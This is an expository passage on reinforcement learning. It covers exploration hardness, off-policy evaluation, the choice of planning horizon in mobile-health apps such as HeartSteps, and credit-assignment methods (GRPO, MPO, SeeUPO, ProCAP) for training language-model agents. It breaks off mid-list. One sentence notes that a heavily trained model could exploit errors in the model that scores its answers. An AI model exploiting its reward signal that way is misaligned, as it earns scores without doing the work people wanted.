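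These results mean that better prediction alone cannot guarantee efficient exploration. They do not show that typical tasks are hard, because the difficult MDPs contain encrypted observations, unlike tasks with ordinary camera images. Golowich and colleagues also list three cases in which regression is enough: tasks with one decision, those with deterministic transitions, and those where the available data already cover all the hidden states. A designer with good logged data or a reasonable starting policy may be close to the third case.

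### What an agent needs besides regression

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, showed that, under a mild condition on the class of decoders, an agent that can solve two-context regression efficiently can also explore block MDPs efficiently. In this slightly harder version of regression, the label depends on the hidden states behind two observations instead of one. For example, a model might use two consecutive camera images to predict which action the agent took between them. They also proved that any efficient method of exploring can solve two-context regression, so no easier task would be enough in general.

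Ordinary regression is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try again from there. The agents facing the trillion locks lacked this ability. A designer can often provide it for a computer game by saving and reloading, but not for a patient or a customer.

Rohatgi and Foster gave cryptographic evidence that the corresponding version of ordinary regression is not enough for computationally efficient learning in low-rank MDPs, even when the agent can return to earlier observations. Low-rank MDPs are a broader class that includes block MDPs.

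Linear values can also be hard to use. If all policies have linear values, an agent with a simulator can find a good policy efficiently. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, studied the case where only the policies in a given set are known to have linear values, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the best of them. For a natural set of greedy policies, they proved that coming within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard, even with a simulator and only two actions, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For policies that choose actions randomly, with probabilities based on a linear score, they showed that the computing time needed grows almost exponentially with the cube root of the number of features, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of logic problems.

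## Why a shorter view can win when data are few

Even with unlimited computing time, an agent can plan only with what it has learned, which in many applications is very little. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests walks, makes at most five decisions a day about each user, or 450 in a 90-day trial, and its rewards, which are step counts, are noisy. With so few data, a designer has to choose between two kinds of error. An agent that ignores the later consequences of its actions is biased, so it may settle on a poor policy even with more data. An agent that models those consequences avoids this bias, but its estimates have higher variance, meaning they vary a lot from one small data set to the next.

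### Weighting records from another policy

The variance is easiest to see in off-policy evaluation. Suppose the messaging app has randomly chosen whether to send or wait and kept a log. Its designers want to know how much reward a different policy would have earned.

Start with a single decision. Let b(a | x) be the probability that the logging policy chose action a in context x, and π(a | x) the probability that the new policy would. Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by

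w = π(a | x) / b(a | x)

and averages the results. The log contains action a with probability b(a | x), so the expected value of w · r is

Σ b(a | x) · [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] · r(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) · r(x, a), summing over actions a,

which is what the new policy would earn. This works as long as the logging policy sometimes took every action that the new policy might take. YouTube's policy gradient recommender used the same ratio to correct its training data.

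If the app sent messages half of the time and the new policy always sends one, each record with a message counts twice and the other half of the records go unused. But if a shop recommended one of 1,000 items at random, a policy that always recommends a particular item matches only about one record in 1,000, and each match counts 1,000 times. Aouali notes that the variance can be very high when the logging policy rarely took the action that the new policy takes.

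With H decisions, the method has to weight whole runs. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state times the probability of each action and each transition. The transitions are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / b(a_H | s_H)].

The designers therefore need no model of how users react, but the weights multiply across steps. If the logged actions were chosen at random from two equally likely options over 20 steps, about one run in a million matches a given deterministic policy, and that run has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A log of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is 0. If one run does match, the estimate is about 105 times its reward.

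The problem is much milder when the new policy resembles the old one. If the logged action matches the new policy's choice 90% of the time, 12% of 20-step runs match at every step, and each has a weight of about 8.

### Two remedies and what they assume

The earlier example of a user who is either rested or tired illustrates the options. A message earns 1 from a rested user and 0.2 from a tired one, while waiting earns 0.6 from a rested user and 0.1 from a tired one. The user is tired after a message and rested after a wait. In each logged run, the app starts with a rested user and makes 20 random decisions. The table shows the average estimates from three weighting methods for two new policies, and how many logged runs each method needs before its typical error for "always wait" falls to 10%.

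| Method | Always send | Always wait | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True total | 4.8 | 12.0 | |
| Weight each decision alone, ignoring tiredness | 12.4 | 7.25 | No number is enough |
| Weight whole runs | 4.8 | 12.0 | 105 million |
| Weight each state and action | 4.8 | 12.0 | 24 |

Weighting each decision alone treats the problem as a bandit and ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Users in the log are rested half of the time because the random policy kept letting them recover. If the app always sent, its users would almost always be tired.

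**Per-state weighting** corrects for this. It multiplies π/b for the current decision by a second ratio, the chance of being in that state at that step under the new policy divided by the chance under the old one. After the first step, a user in the log is rested half the time, and a user who never gets a message is always rested. The weight for waiting with a rested user is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, however long the run is.

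This method assumes that the recorded state includes everything that matters for the future, and that the log covers every state the new policy would reach. It also needs the second ratio, which designers can rarely know in advance, though the 24 runs in the table treat it as known. When designers don't know it, they have to estimate how the new policy would move users between states, and errors in that estimate bias the result.

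**Doubly robust estimation** starts from a model's prediction r̂ and uses the weights only to correct it. For one decision, the estimate from each record is

Σ π(a′ | x) · r̂(x, a′) + w · [r − r̂(x, a)], summing over actions a′,

where a is the logged action. It is right on average if either the model or the logging probabilities are right, which explains the name. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for a message that really earns 1. The weight then multiplies an error of 0.1 instead of a reward of 1, so it adds a tenth as much noise.

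For longer runs, the method applies the same correction at every step, from the last to the first. It still multiplies the weights together, but their product now scales the model's errors and the randomness that no model can predict. The noise is small only if both are small, so much of the problem returns when the model is inaccurate.

Analyses of real health data need a remedy like this. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used data from the first HeartSteps study, in which an app sent suggestions with a probability of 0.6 to 44 adults over 42 days, to estimate how well the app would do if it sent a suggestion whenever an available user was at home or at work. Even for a user who was always available and always in one of those places, the chance that all 210 logged decisions match this policy is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

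### Between a bandit and an MDP

Many logs come from problems where actions affect the next state only some of the time. *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's search engine. A customer who knows what to buy types a query unrelated to the last one, so each search is a bandit problem. A browsing customer types a series of related queries, and a good result for one can lead to the next.

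Their method estimates how much a new policy gains over the logging policy by changing one step at a time, from the last step to the first. The gain from changing step h is

(change in immediate reward) + Σ Δ(x′) · V(x′), summing over next states x′,

where V(x′) is the value of the next state under the new policy, and Δ(x′) is how much more or less likely that state becomes when the new policy chooses the action. The first term is a bandit estimate. The second is the only place where the uncertainty about later steps enters, and Δ scales it.

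Suppose the agent knows the value of each next state to within 1, and the new action moves 1% of the probability from one next state to another. The uncertainty about these values then adds at most 0.02 to the uncertainty about this step. Standard methods pass back the full uncertainty about later steps, which makes them needlessly conservative about any change to the policy. The method of Krishnamurthy and colleagues passes back none of this uncertainty when the estimated influence is zero.

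The Bayesian test described earlier has to treat an environment as either a bandit problem or a planning problem. The method of Krishnamurthy and colleagues can use whatever degree of influence the data show. But it has to estimate Δ from the same log, and any error in Δ is multiplied by the value of the next states. When those values are large and the log is small, the error can be as harmful as the uncertainty the method avoids. So far, the evidence that the method produces better policies comes from toy environments.

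### Planning less far than the task lasts

Shortening the planning horizon is a simpler way to limit the noise. An agent meant to do well over the next 100 steps can plan as if only the next three mattered. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can give a better policy, even when it is judged over the full horizon.

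They studied model-based learners, which plan as if their estimates were exact. Suppose such an agent has two messages to choose from. The first earns 0.6 immediately and the second 0.5, and the agent knows this. Each leaves the user rested half of the time, and a rested user is worth 1 more than a tired one, so the first message is better. The agent has tried each message ten times:

- If γ is 0.9, the agent picks the worse message whenever that message happened to leave at least two more users rested than the other did. This occurs in 25% of data sets.
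- If γ is 0.3, the difference has to be at least four users, which occurs in 6% of data sets.
- If γ is 0, the agent always picks the better message.

A larger γ makes the agent more sensitive to noise in its data. Jiang and colleagues connect this to overfitting in supervised learning, where a model that is too flexible fits the noise in a small data set. They fix the states, actions and rewards, and count the policies that would be best for at least one set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, there is only one, the greedy policy, because transitions don't affect which policy is best. When γ is close to 1, there are at least Aˢ⁻², where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

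The count never falls as γ rises. In the proof, a process in which some policy is best at a small γ is slowed down by making it stay in the same state most of the time, so that the same policy is best at a larger γ. For example, a process with γ = 0.5 has the same best policy as a copy with γ = 0.9 that stays in the same state eight times out of nine. So every policy that can be best at 0.5 can also be best at 0.9.

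Let L be the true effective horizon, ℓ the horizon the agent plans with, and n the number of times it has tried each action in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with the estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(L − ℓ) + 2ℓ² · √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n),

where N is the number of policies that can be best at horizon ℓ. The first term is the bias from looking less far ahead, and it shrinks as ℓ grows. The second is the noise, and it grows with ℓ. If we ignore slow changes in the logarithm, the ℓ that minimises the sum is proportional to √n, so an agent with four times as much data should plan about twice as far ahead.

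The formula is too loose to choose ℓ in practice. With ten states, two actions, L = 100 and 10,000 tries of each action in each state, it gives a best horizon of about ten steps but guarantees only that the loss there is below 95 out of 100.

### The experiment with random MDPs

Jiang and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five of the ten states. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, with ten random actions per run. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored each resulting policy in the true MDP with its true γ of 0.99.

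The loss was U-shaped in γ, with very small and very large values doing worse than intermediate ones. Even with 50 runs, which give about 25 tries of each action in each state, the best γ was on average below about 0.65. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all of the individual MDPs.

These MDPs suit a short view. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so a mistake soon stops mattering. In the combination lock, where the reward comes only at the end, an agent that plans three steps ahead would have no reason to press the right first button. The experiment is good evidence that the best planning horizon depends on the amount of data, but its best values of γ will not carry over to other problems.

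The same pattern appeared without any learning from data. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate simulator but limited how many possible futures it could sample before each decision. In a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps, an intermediate search depth did best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, which means estimating one model from part of the data, planning with several values of γ, and scoring the policies in a second model estimated from the rest. In the random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data, whereas no single γ did well for all amounts. Cross-validation is less reliable when data are very scarce, because the second model is also inaccurate. That model may contain less randomness than the real environment, which can make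 a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

Lefebvre and Durand extended the analysis to agents that see only part of the state. They proved that when several states produce the same observation, the agent's actions influence its next observation no more than they influence the underlying state, and usually less. This suggests that agents with poor information should plan less far ahead. They gain less from planning, but they may still do much worse than an agent that sees everything, as the messaging app that could not see tiredness did.

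### HeartSteps: a bandit with a price on each message

Mobile health is hard for both approaches. A greedy agent is likely to send so many messages that people tire of them, and a planning agent has very few data to learn from. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reviewed five earlier health apps that learned while running, and found that four of them aimed only at the immediate reward. The fifth set daily step goals for a week at a time, using a model of how each person's step count changed.

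The first HeartSteps study sent suggestions with fixed probabilities instead of using a learning algorithm, and its data showed that the suggestions' effect weakened the longer people took part. Liao and colleagues used these data to design the second version, for people with stage 1 hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure). Its reward is the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision, and its algorithm is a bandit with two additions to account for delayed burden.

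The first addition is a "dosage" variable in the state. At each decision, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent any suggestion since the last decision. If a user receives a suggestion every time, the dosage approaches 20. Without suggestions, it takes nearly three days to halve. The bandit can therefore learn that suggestions work less well when the dosage is high.

The second addition is a threshold that a suggestion has to beat. Every night, the algorithm does the following:

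1. It updates its estimate of the immediate effect of a suggestion in each context, including how uncertain the estimate is.
2. It builds a small MDP in which only the dosage responds to the app's actions. Location, weather and the user's availability arrive at random, whatever the app does.
3. It solves this MDP by dynamic programming and calculates how much future reward a suggestion costs at each dosage. This cost is the threshold.
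4. The next day, it sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate effect is larger than the threshold, but never below 10% or above 80%.

Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An ordinary bandit uses a threshold of 0. The confidence that the effect exceeds this threshold is 84%, so the app sends with the maximum probability of 80%. A threshold of 0.05 lowers the probability of sending to 69%, and a threshold of 0.15 lowers it to 31%.

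The small MDP needs few data because it has only one variable that actions can change and because it starts from estimates based on the first study. Gazi and colleagues explain that estimates of a full value function for each participant would have varied too much, so the designers accepted the bias of using data from a different group of people. The limits of 10% and 80% are partly meant to help later off-policy evaluation, since they keep the weight of any single decision from exceeding 10.

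Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations based on data from 37 participants. It earned more reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. A discount factor of γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten decisions, or two days, was selected each time over both longer and shorter horizons. But the algorithm also handled errors in the reward model better than the standard bandit, so some of the gain may not come from planning.

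### What happened with real users

In the pilot of the second version, seven of the first eight participants walked more after their decision times than in their first week, when they received no suggestions. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour. The pilot had no comparison group, so the increase could reflect the novelty of the app or a change in the season. The later trial can't rule out these explanations either. Veeva's *An mHealth Mobile Application Supporting Maintenance of Physical Activity*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 118 participants in a single group.

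The pilot was more useful for showing where the design fell short. One participant did not respond to suggestions at all, but the app kept sending them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another responded well at first and then began to tire, but the threshold took about six days to lower the probability noticeably. Liao and colleagues wanted a measure of burden that reacts faster, fewer messages when there is little evidence that they work, and learning that draws on other participants' data.

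With so few data per person, an algorithm that chooses partly at random can appear to have learned a user's habits by chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a check for this using HeartSteps data from 91 users. They simulate each user 500 times with a model in which suggestions have no effect, rerun the algorithm, and count how often it still appears to have learned something. The real trial gives evidence of personalisation only if it contains clearly more such cases than the simulations.

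The largest trial so far tested a simpler bandit. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States and analysed 7,711 of them. One group received no messages. The other three received one message a day for 60 days, which the app chose at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey for another, and with a contextual bandit for the third. The bandit chose among six themes and two times of day, and acted at random on 20% to 30% of days. Its reward was the change in steps from the person's usual level over the next 24 hours. The bandit could account for delayed burden only through its state, which included the past week's messages and walking.

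The table shows how many more daily steps the bandit group gained than each other group, compared with the month before the trial.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random messages | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.076) |
| Fixed rules | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.098) |

Participants averaged about 5,600 steps a day beforehand, so 210 steps is an increase of just under 4%. The trial's four primary comparisons were all between groups in month 2, and none was statistically significant. They did not include the comparison with no messages. Random messages and fixed rules did no better than sending nothing, which suggests that any gain came from the learning.

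The bandit could choose which message to send but not whether to send one, so it could not give a tired user a day off even if its state showed that they were tired. Lee and colleagues suggest that a future version could adapt message frequency and use information about weather and mood, and they call for ways to make the effect last longer. Their trial did not test a planning algorithm, so it does not show whether one would have done better with 60 decisions per person.

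For the fifth version of HeartSteps, Gazi and colleagues describe an early design that changes the algorithm's reward from steps in the next half hour to a person's daily commitment to being active. The team drew a causal diagram of how each suggestion affects that commitment and the person's use of the app. The diagram helps them decide which variables to include in the state and which short-term signals can stand in for slower outcomes. A correct diagram leaves the algorithm fewer relationships to learn from each user's few hundred decisions, but any mistakes in the diagram carry over into the algorithm.

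## Training language models on single answers and on long tasks

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, each a word or part of a word. If every token counts as a decision, the model makes about as many decisions in a page of text as HeartSteps makes about a person in a whole trial. Engineers can also count the whole page as one decision, as they do in much of the work on training these models.

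This training starts after a model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths solution is right.

### One answer, described in two ways

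Many methods that learn from human preferences treat the problem as a contextual bandit, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt is the context, the complete answer is the action, and the prompts are independent of one another. The goal is to maximise the average reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the model they started with, because the model that scores the answers makes mistakes that a heavily trained model could exploit.

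*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents, models the same task as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the end of the state gives the next state, with no randomness. In the simplest case, the reward is 0 until the last token.

This MDP resembles the combination lock, but its states contain only what the model has written, so they do not show whether the agent is still on the right path. Describing the answer token by token therefore adds no feedback, because a bandit agent also knows what it has written.

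It doesn't change the learning rule either. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. A policy gradient method adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of an answer, in proportion to its reward R. With ∇ for that direction, the two descriptions give

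R · ∇ log π(y | x) = R · Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens), summing over tokens i.

A language model's whole answer can be treated as one action, or each token can be treated as a separate action. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that both descriptions have the same expected reward and the same gradient, as long as they use the same rewards and stopping rules and do not discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would shrink to 0.37 after 100 tokens and to 0.00004 after 1,000, so the model would learn to give short answers.

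### The value of a partial answer

The two descriptions differ once a training method estimates how good a partial answer is. Suppose a model solves a maths problem half the time. In one attempt it picks a good method, which raises its chance of success to 90%. It then makes an arithmetic slip, which lowers the chance to 10%, and gives a wrong answer.

| Part of the answer | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit by part | Credit for the answer as a whole |
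| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the method | 50% | 90% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| The arithmetic slip | 90% | 10% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| The final answer | 10% | 0% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The credits for the parts add up to −0.5, the result (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.5). A bandit method applies that −0.5 to every token, so it discourages the good method along with the slip.

This mistake averages out over many attempts. Of 100 attempts that choose the good method, about 90 succeed and get +0.5 while ten fail and get −0.5, so the average is +0.4, the same credit the method gets in the table. Both kinds of credit push the model in the same direction on average, but credit by part is less noisy, so the model can learn from fewer attempts.

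Assigning credit to each part requires knowing the chances of success, which are unknown. PPO, the neural-network algorithm used earlier in the share-selling simulation, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate them. Pernot and Retault (2026) note in *Drowning in Routine* that a critic for a large language model doubles the size of the system and is hard to train accurately. If the critic's estimates are systematically wrong, the credit will be wrong too.

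### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer gets the credit

A = (R − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If three of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a credit of 0.625/0.518 = +1.21 and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.518 = −0.72. Every token in an answer gets that answer's credit.

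Unlike an ordinary bandit agent, a training program can repeat a context any number of times, so it can observe the rewards of eight actions for the same prompt. Averaging those rewards takes little compute and gives an estimate of how hard the prompt is.

GRPO and PPO reuse each batch of answers and limit how far an answer's or token's probability can move, a technique called clipping. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparison within groups combined with clipping converges on the best policy in the contextual bandit case, where the task has one turn and the whole answer counts as one action. The proof requires that the method not divide by the group's standard deviation. With several turns, or with tokens as actions, the group average measures the value of the starting prompt, not of the situation the agent has reached. The difference averages out in a single plain gradient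 step, but clipping stops it from cancelling.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups, and every token in those groups gets a credit of 0.

### When something else writes part of the text

An agent that uses tools writes only some of the text it works with. In each turn, it may reason, send a search query or run a program, and then read the result. Hu and colleagues describe a task with one turn as a contextual bandit. They describe a task with several turns as a standard MDP because what the agent does in one turn affects what it reads in the next.

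Developers can still train a chatbot as a bandit by using the conversation so far as the context and the next message as the action. This makes the chatbot greedy, because it learns to maximise only the reward for its next message. Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request and rates every message from 0 to 1. If the chatbot guesses what the user meant, the user rates the guess 0.5 and the next message 0.5. If the chatbot asks, the user rates the question 0.3 and the next message 0.9. Asking earns a higher total, 1.2 instead of 1.0, so training on the whole conversation favours it, but training on single messages favours guessing.

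The replies are part of the state, but the agent does not choose them. Training methods therefore let the model read the replies but adjust only the probability of the text the model writes. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) and Cheng and colleagues both do this. The probabilities of the replies do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient, much as the transition probabilities cancelled in importance weighting. The gradient is therefore still the same whether each turn or each token is treated as an action.

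The replies an agent receives during a task add luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing its task, and a well-chosen search raises this to 60% on average. Half of the time the search engine returns a useful page and the chance rises to 90%. Otherwise it falls to 30%. The search deserves a credit of +0.1, but the observed change is +0.4 or −0.2. In a single answer, every change in the chance of success comes from the model's own tokens.

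Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show what this does to a known formula. When training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the reward of a single answer equals a constant for the prompt plus

β · log(probability of the answer under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The formula holds because the values of all the partial answers cancel. For an agent they do not cancel, since every reply adds a surprise, the difference between the value it led to and the value the agent could have expected. Oh and colleagues proved that the log-ratio still measures how much better an action is than the trained model's average action. They used it to score the steps of finished runs and to pick the best of eight attempts, but not for training.

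A developer can check a critic's value estimate for a half-written answer by restoring the text and letting the model finish it a hundred times. Oh and colleagues point out that this fails when an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

### One number for a whole run

GRPO gives every token in a run of many turns the same credit, just as it does for a single answer. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". Training therefore reinforces mistakes made in successful runs and discourages good moves made in failed ones.

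Some versions adjust the comparison between runs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes one that counts a run once for each of its turns when calculating the group's average. If two runs succeed in five turns each and two fail in 15 turns each, the average is 10/40 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Every turn of a successful run gets +1.73 and every turn of a failed one gets −0.58, so the credits add up to zero over all 40 turns. The turns within one run still get the same credit.

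How much harm this does depends on the task, and Pernot and Retault give the clearest account of why. They call a turn critical if the choice of action affects the final result, and routine otherwise. A coding agent deciding which file contains a bug is at a critical turn. Whether it then runs all the tests or only the failing one makes little difference to the result. The decision density is the share of turns that are critical.

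When an agent happens to run all the tests, GRPO makes that choice more likely if the run succeeds and less likely if it fails. If the choice doesn't affect the outcome, these updates average to zero, but each one adds noise. A perfect critic avoids this noise by giving routine turns exactly zero credit. Pernot and Retault proved that if the critical part of a task stays the same while the number of routine turns grows, the signal-to-noise advantage of turn-level credit grows like 1/√(decision density), where decision density is the fraction of turns that are critical. With four critical turns in 100, the advantage is a factor of about five.

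They tested this on a maze of doors in which they could add routine choices at will, using a small neural network:

- When every turn was critical, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times higher with a perfect critic than with GRPO-style credit. Training to a 90% success rate took the same number of steps either way.
- When one turn in 51 was critical, the ratio was 17.4 times higher. In a second experiment with an imperfect critic, GRPO-style credit needed about twice as many training steps.

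So a large gain in signal produced a much smaller gain in training speed. An inaccurate critic reduces the gain further, because its errors add noise back to the routine turns. If the critic's error variance is 0.25 on Pernot and Retault's scale, the factor for a decision density of 0.02 falls from about seven to about two. They did not test real language agents.

A similar imbalance exists within turns. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, counted the tokens a 3-billion-parameter model produced while playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Only 4% stated a move, and the rest were reasoning. Giving each reasoning token a weight of 0.1 raises the moves' share of the update from 4% to 29%. The method also gives extra weight to move tokens that a fixed copy of the model was unsure about.

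With PPO, this raised the success rate on small Sudoku puzzles from 16.2% to 81.4% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 81.2% to 95.7% for one with 1.5 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 11 points on Sokoban. On a simulated shopping site, the same model's rate of completing a purchase rose 2.3 points from 96.9%, while its rate of buying the right product rose from 22.7% to 36.7%. Removing the weight on reasoning entirely made training on the shopping task collapse.

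### Credit at two scales

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues published Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), which gives credit to turns first and then divides it among tokens. They had examined a critic's estimates in 2,048 runs of a search agent. In the median run, 89.5% of the variation in the estimated value came from differences between turns, and only the rest from changes within them. MPO works as follows:

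1. The critic estimates the value at the start of every turn. The raw credit of a turn is the change in value by the start of the next turn. For the last turn, it is the final reward minus the value at its start.
2. Working backward, the method adds to each turn's raw credit 0.8 times the credit of the turn after it.
3. It calculates credit for individual tokens from changes in value within the turn, subtracts the average of these credits, and adds the turn's credit. The tokens then differ from one another, but their average is the credit of the turn.
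4. It updates the model, and limits the change in the probability of the whole turn instead of each token.

Here is the calculation for a successful run of three turns:

| Turn | Value at the start | Raw credit | Credit after step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.60 |

The second turn seemed to make things worse, but the run then succeeded, which suggests that the critic's estimate was too low. The factor of 0.8 is a compromise between relying entirely on the critic's estimates (a credit of −0.3) and relying only on the result (+0.3). Applying the factor once per turn lets credit reach earlier turns. If credit were instead multiplied by 0.95 for each token, as it might be in PPO, less than a ten-thousandth would remain after a turn of 200 tokens.

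Step 4 deals with a problem like the one that made importance weights grow very large. If each token in a 100-token turn becomes 1% more likely, the whole turn becomes 2.7 times more likely. A typical limit of 1.2 on each token's probability ratio would let the update continue, but the same limit on the whole turn's ratio would stop it.

Ren and colleagues trained two models on web search, office-style tasks that need tools, and automation. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, or in all three attempts for Claw-Eval.

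| Benchmark | GRPO, 4B model | PPO, 4B | MPO, 4B | GRPO, 30B model | PPO, 30B | MPO, 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| GAIA (assistant questions) | 33.9 | 31.7 | 39.5 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 43.4 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Claw-Eval (agent tasks) | 48.8 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
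| Automation Bench | 4.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 15.0 |

MPO had the best result in every column, including against three other baselines. But on HLE it beat the strongest of those three by 0.7 points with the smaller model and 0.1 with the larger. On Automation Bench, most of the improvement came from having a critic, since PPO solved nearly three times as many tasks as the critic-free GRPO.

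The results also suggest that turn-level credit works better when it is also divided within turns. When Ren and colleagues gave all the tokens in a turn the same credit, the smaller model scored 41.8 on BrowseComp-Plus, 34.2 on GAIA and 7.9 on HLE. These scores are 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than PPO's, and the HLE score is lower than GRPO's. Most of MPO's lead on the search tasks came from dividing the credit within turns. Ren and colleagues trained each setting once and reported the best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

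### Learning the last turn first

Hu and colleagues tried to keep GRPO's main advantage, which is that it needs no critic, in tasks with several turns. Their method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as a separate bandit learner whose payoff is the final reward. Like dynamic programming, it starts from the end:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times, and each run's credit is its reward minus the average of the eight. The method then rescales the credits over the whole batch.
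2. The method updates the model on the last turn of every run.
3. It compares how likely the updated model is to repeat each last turn with how likely the old model was, and multiplies the run's credit by this ratio.
4. It updates the model on the turn before, using the adjusted credits, and continues back to the first turn.

Suppose a run failed because of a mistake in its last turn, and its credit is −0.5. After step 2, the model is 0.8 times as likely to make that mistake, so the credit passed back to earlier turns is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. Earlier turns are penalized less for a mistake that the model is already learning to avoid.

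The tests used two models with 14 billion parameters and runs of at most ten steps. AppWorld tasks require using simulated apps such as music players, and BFCL v4 tests calls to software functions over several turns. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Task and model | PPO | GRPO | GSPO | SeeUPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld, Qwen3 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 32.9 | 63.6 |
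| AppWorld, Qwen2.5 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 24.1 | 50.9 |
| BFCL v4, Qwen3 | 43.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 58.0 |
| BFCL v4, Qwen2.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 55.3 |

GSPO is a version of GRPO that treats a whole sequence as one action when it limits updates. GRPO and GSPO collapsed during training on AppWorld with Qwen2.5, while SeeUPO remained stable. Each SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step on the same eight processors. PPO needed 16 processors because of its critic.

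Hu and colleagues proved that updating the turns in reverse order leads to the best policy, but the proof may not explain why the method works. With Qwen3 on AppWorld, updating the first turn first scored 56.1, well ahead of GRPO, while a random order scored 33.3. A version that did not rescale the credits, which the theory also allows, scored 39.9. The theory also assumes a separate policy for each turn, whereas all turns share the weights of one language model. Hu and colleagues argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in each turn.

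### A judge for every turn

MPO and SeeUPO learn only from the final reward. A different approach is to add feedback on each turn. In ProCAP, which Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProCAP*, a second language model reads the task, up to five earlier turns, and the turn it is judging together with the reply. It does not change during training. The credit is calculated in four steps:

1. The judge labels the turn in three ways: whether it made progress, whether it used known information correctly, and whether it complied with the task's requirements.
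2. Progress is worth +0.5 and losing ground −0.6. Good use of information is worth +0.3 and misuse −0.6. The program adds the highest positive number to the lowest negative one.
3. Errors put a ceiling on the result. The credit can be at most −0.1 if the action caused an error message, and exactly −0.9 if it broke a core requirement, whatever else it achieved.
4. The program subtracts the group's average credit and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

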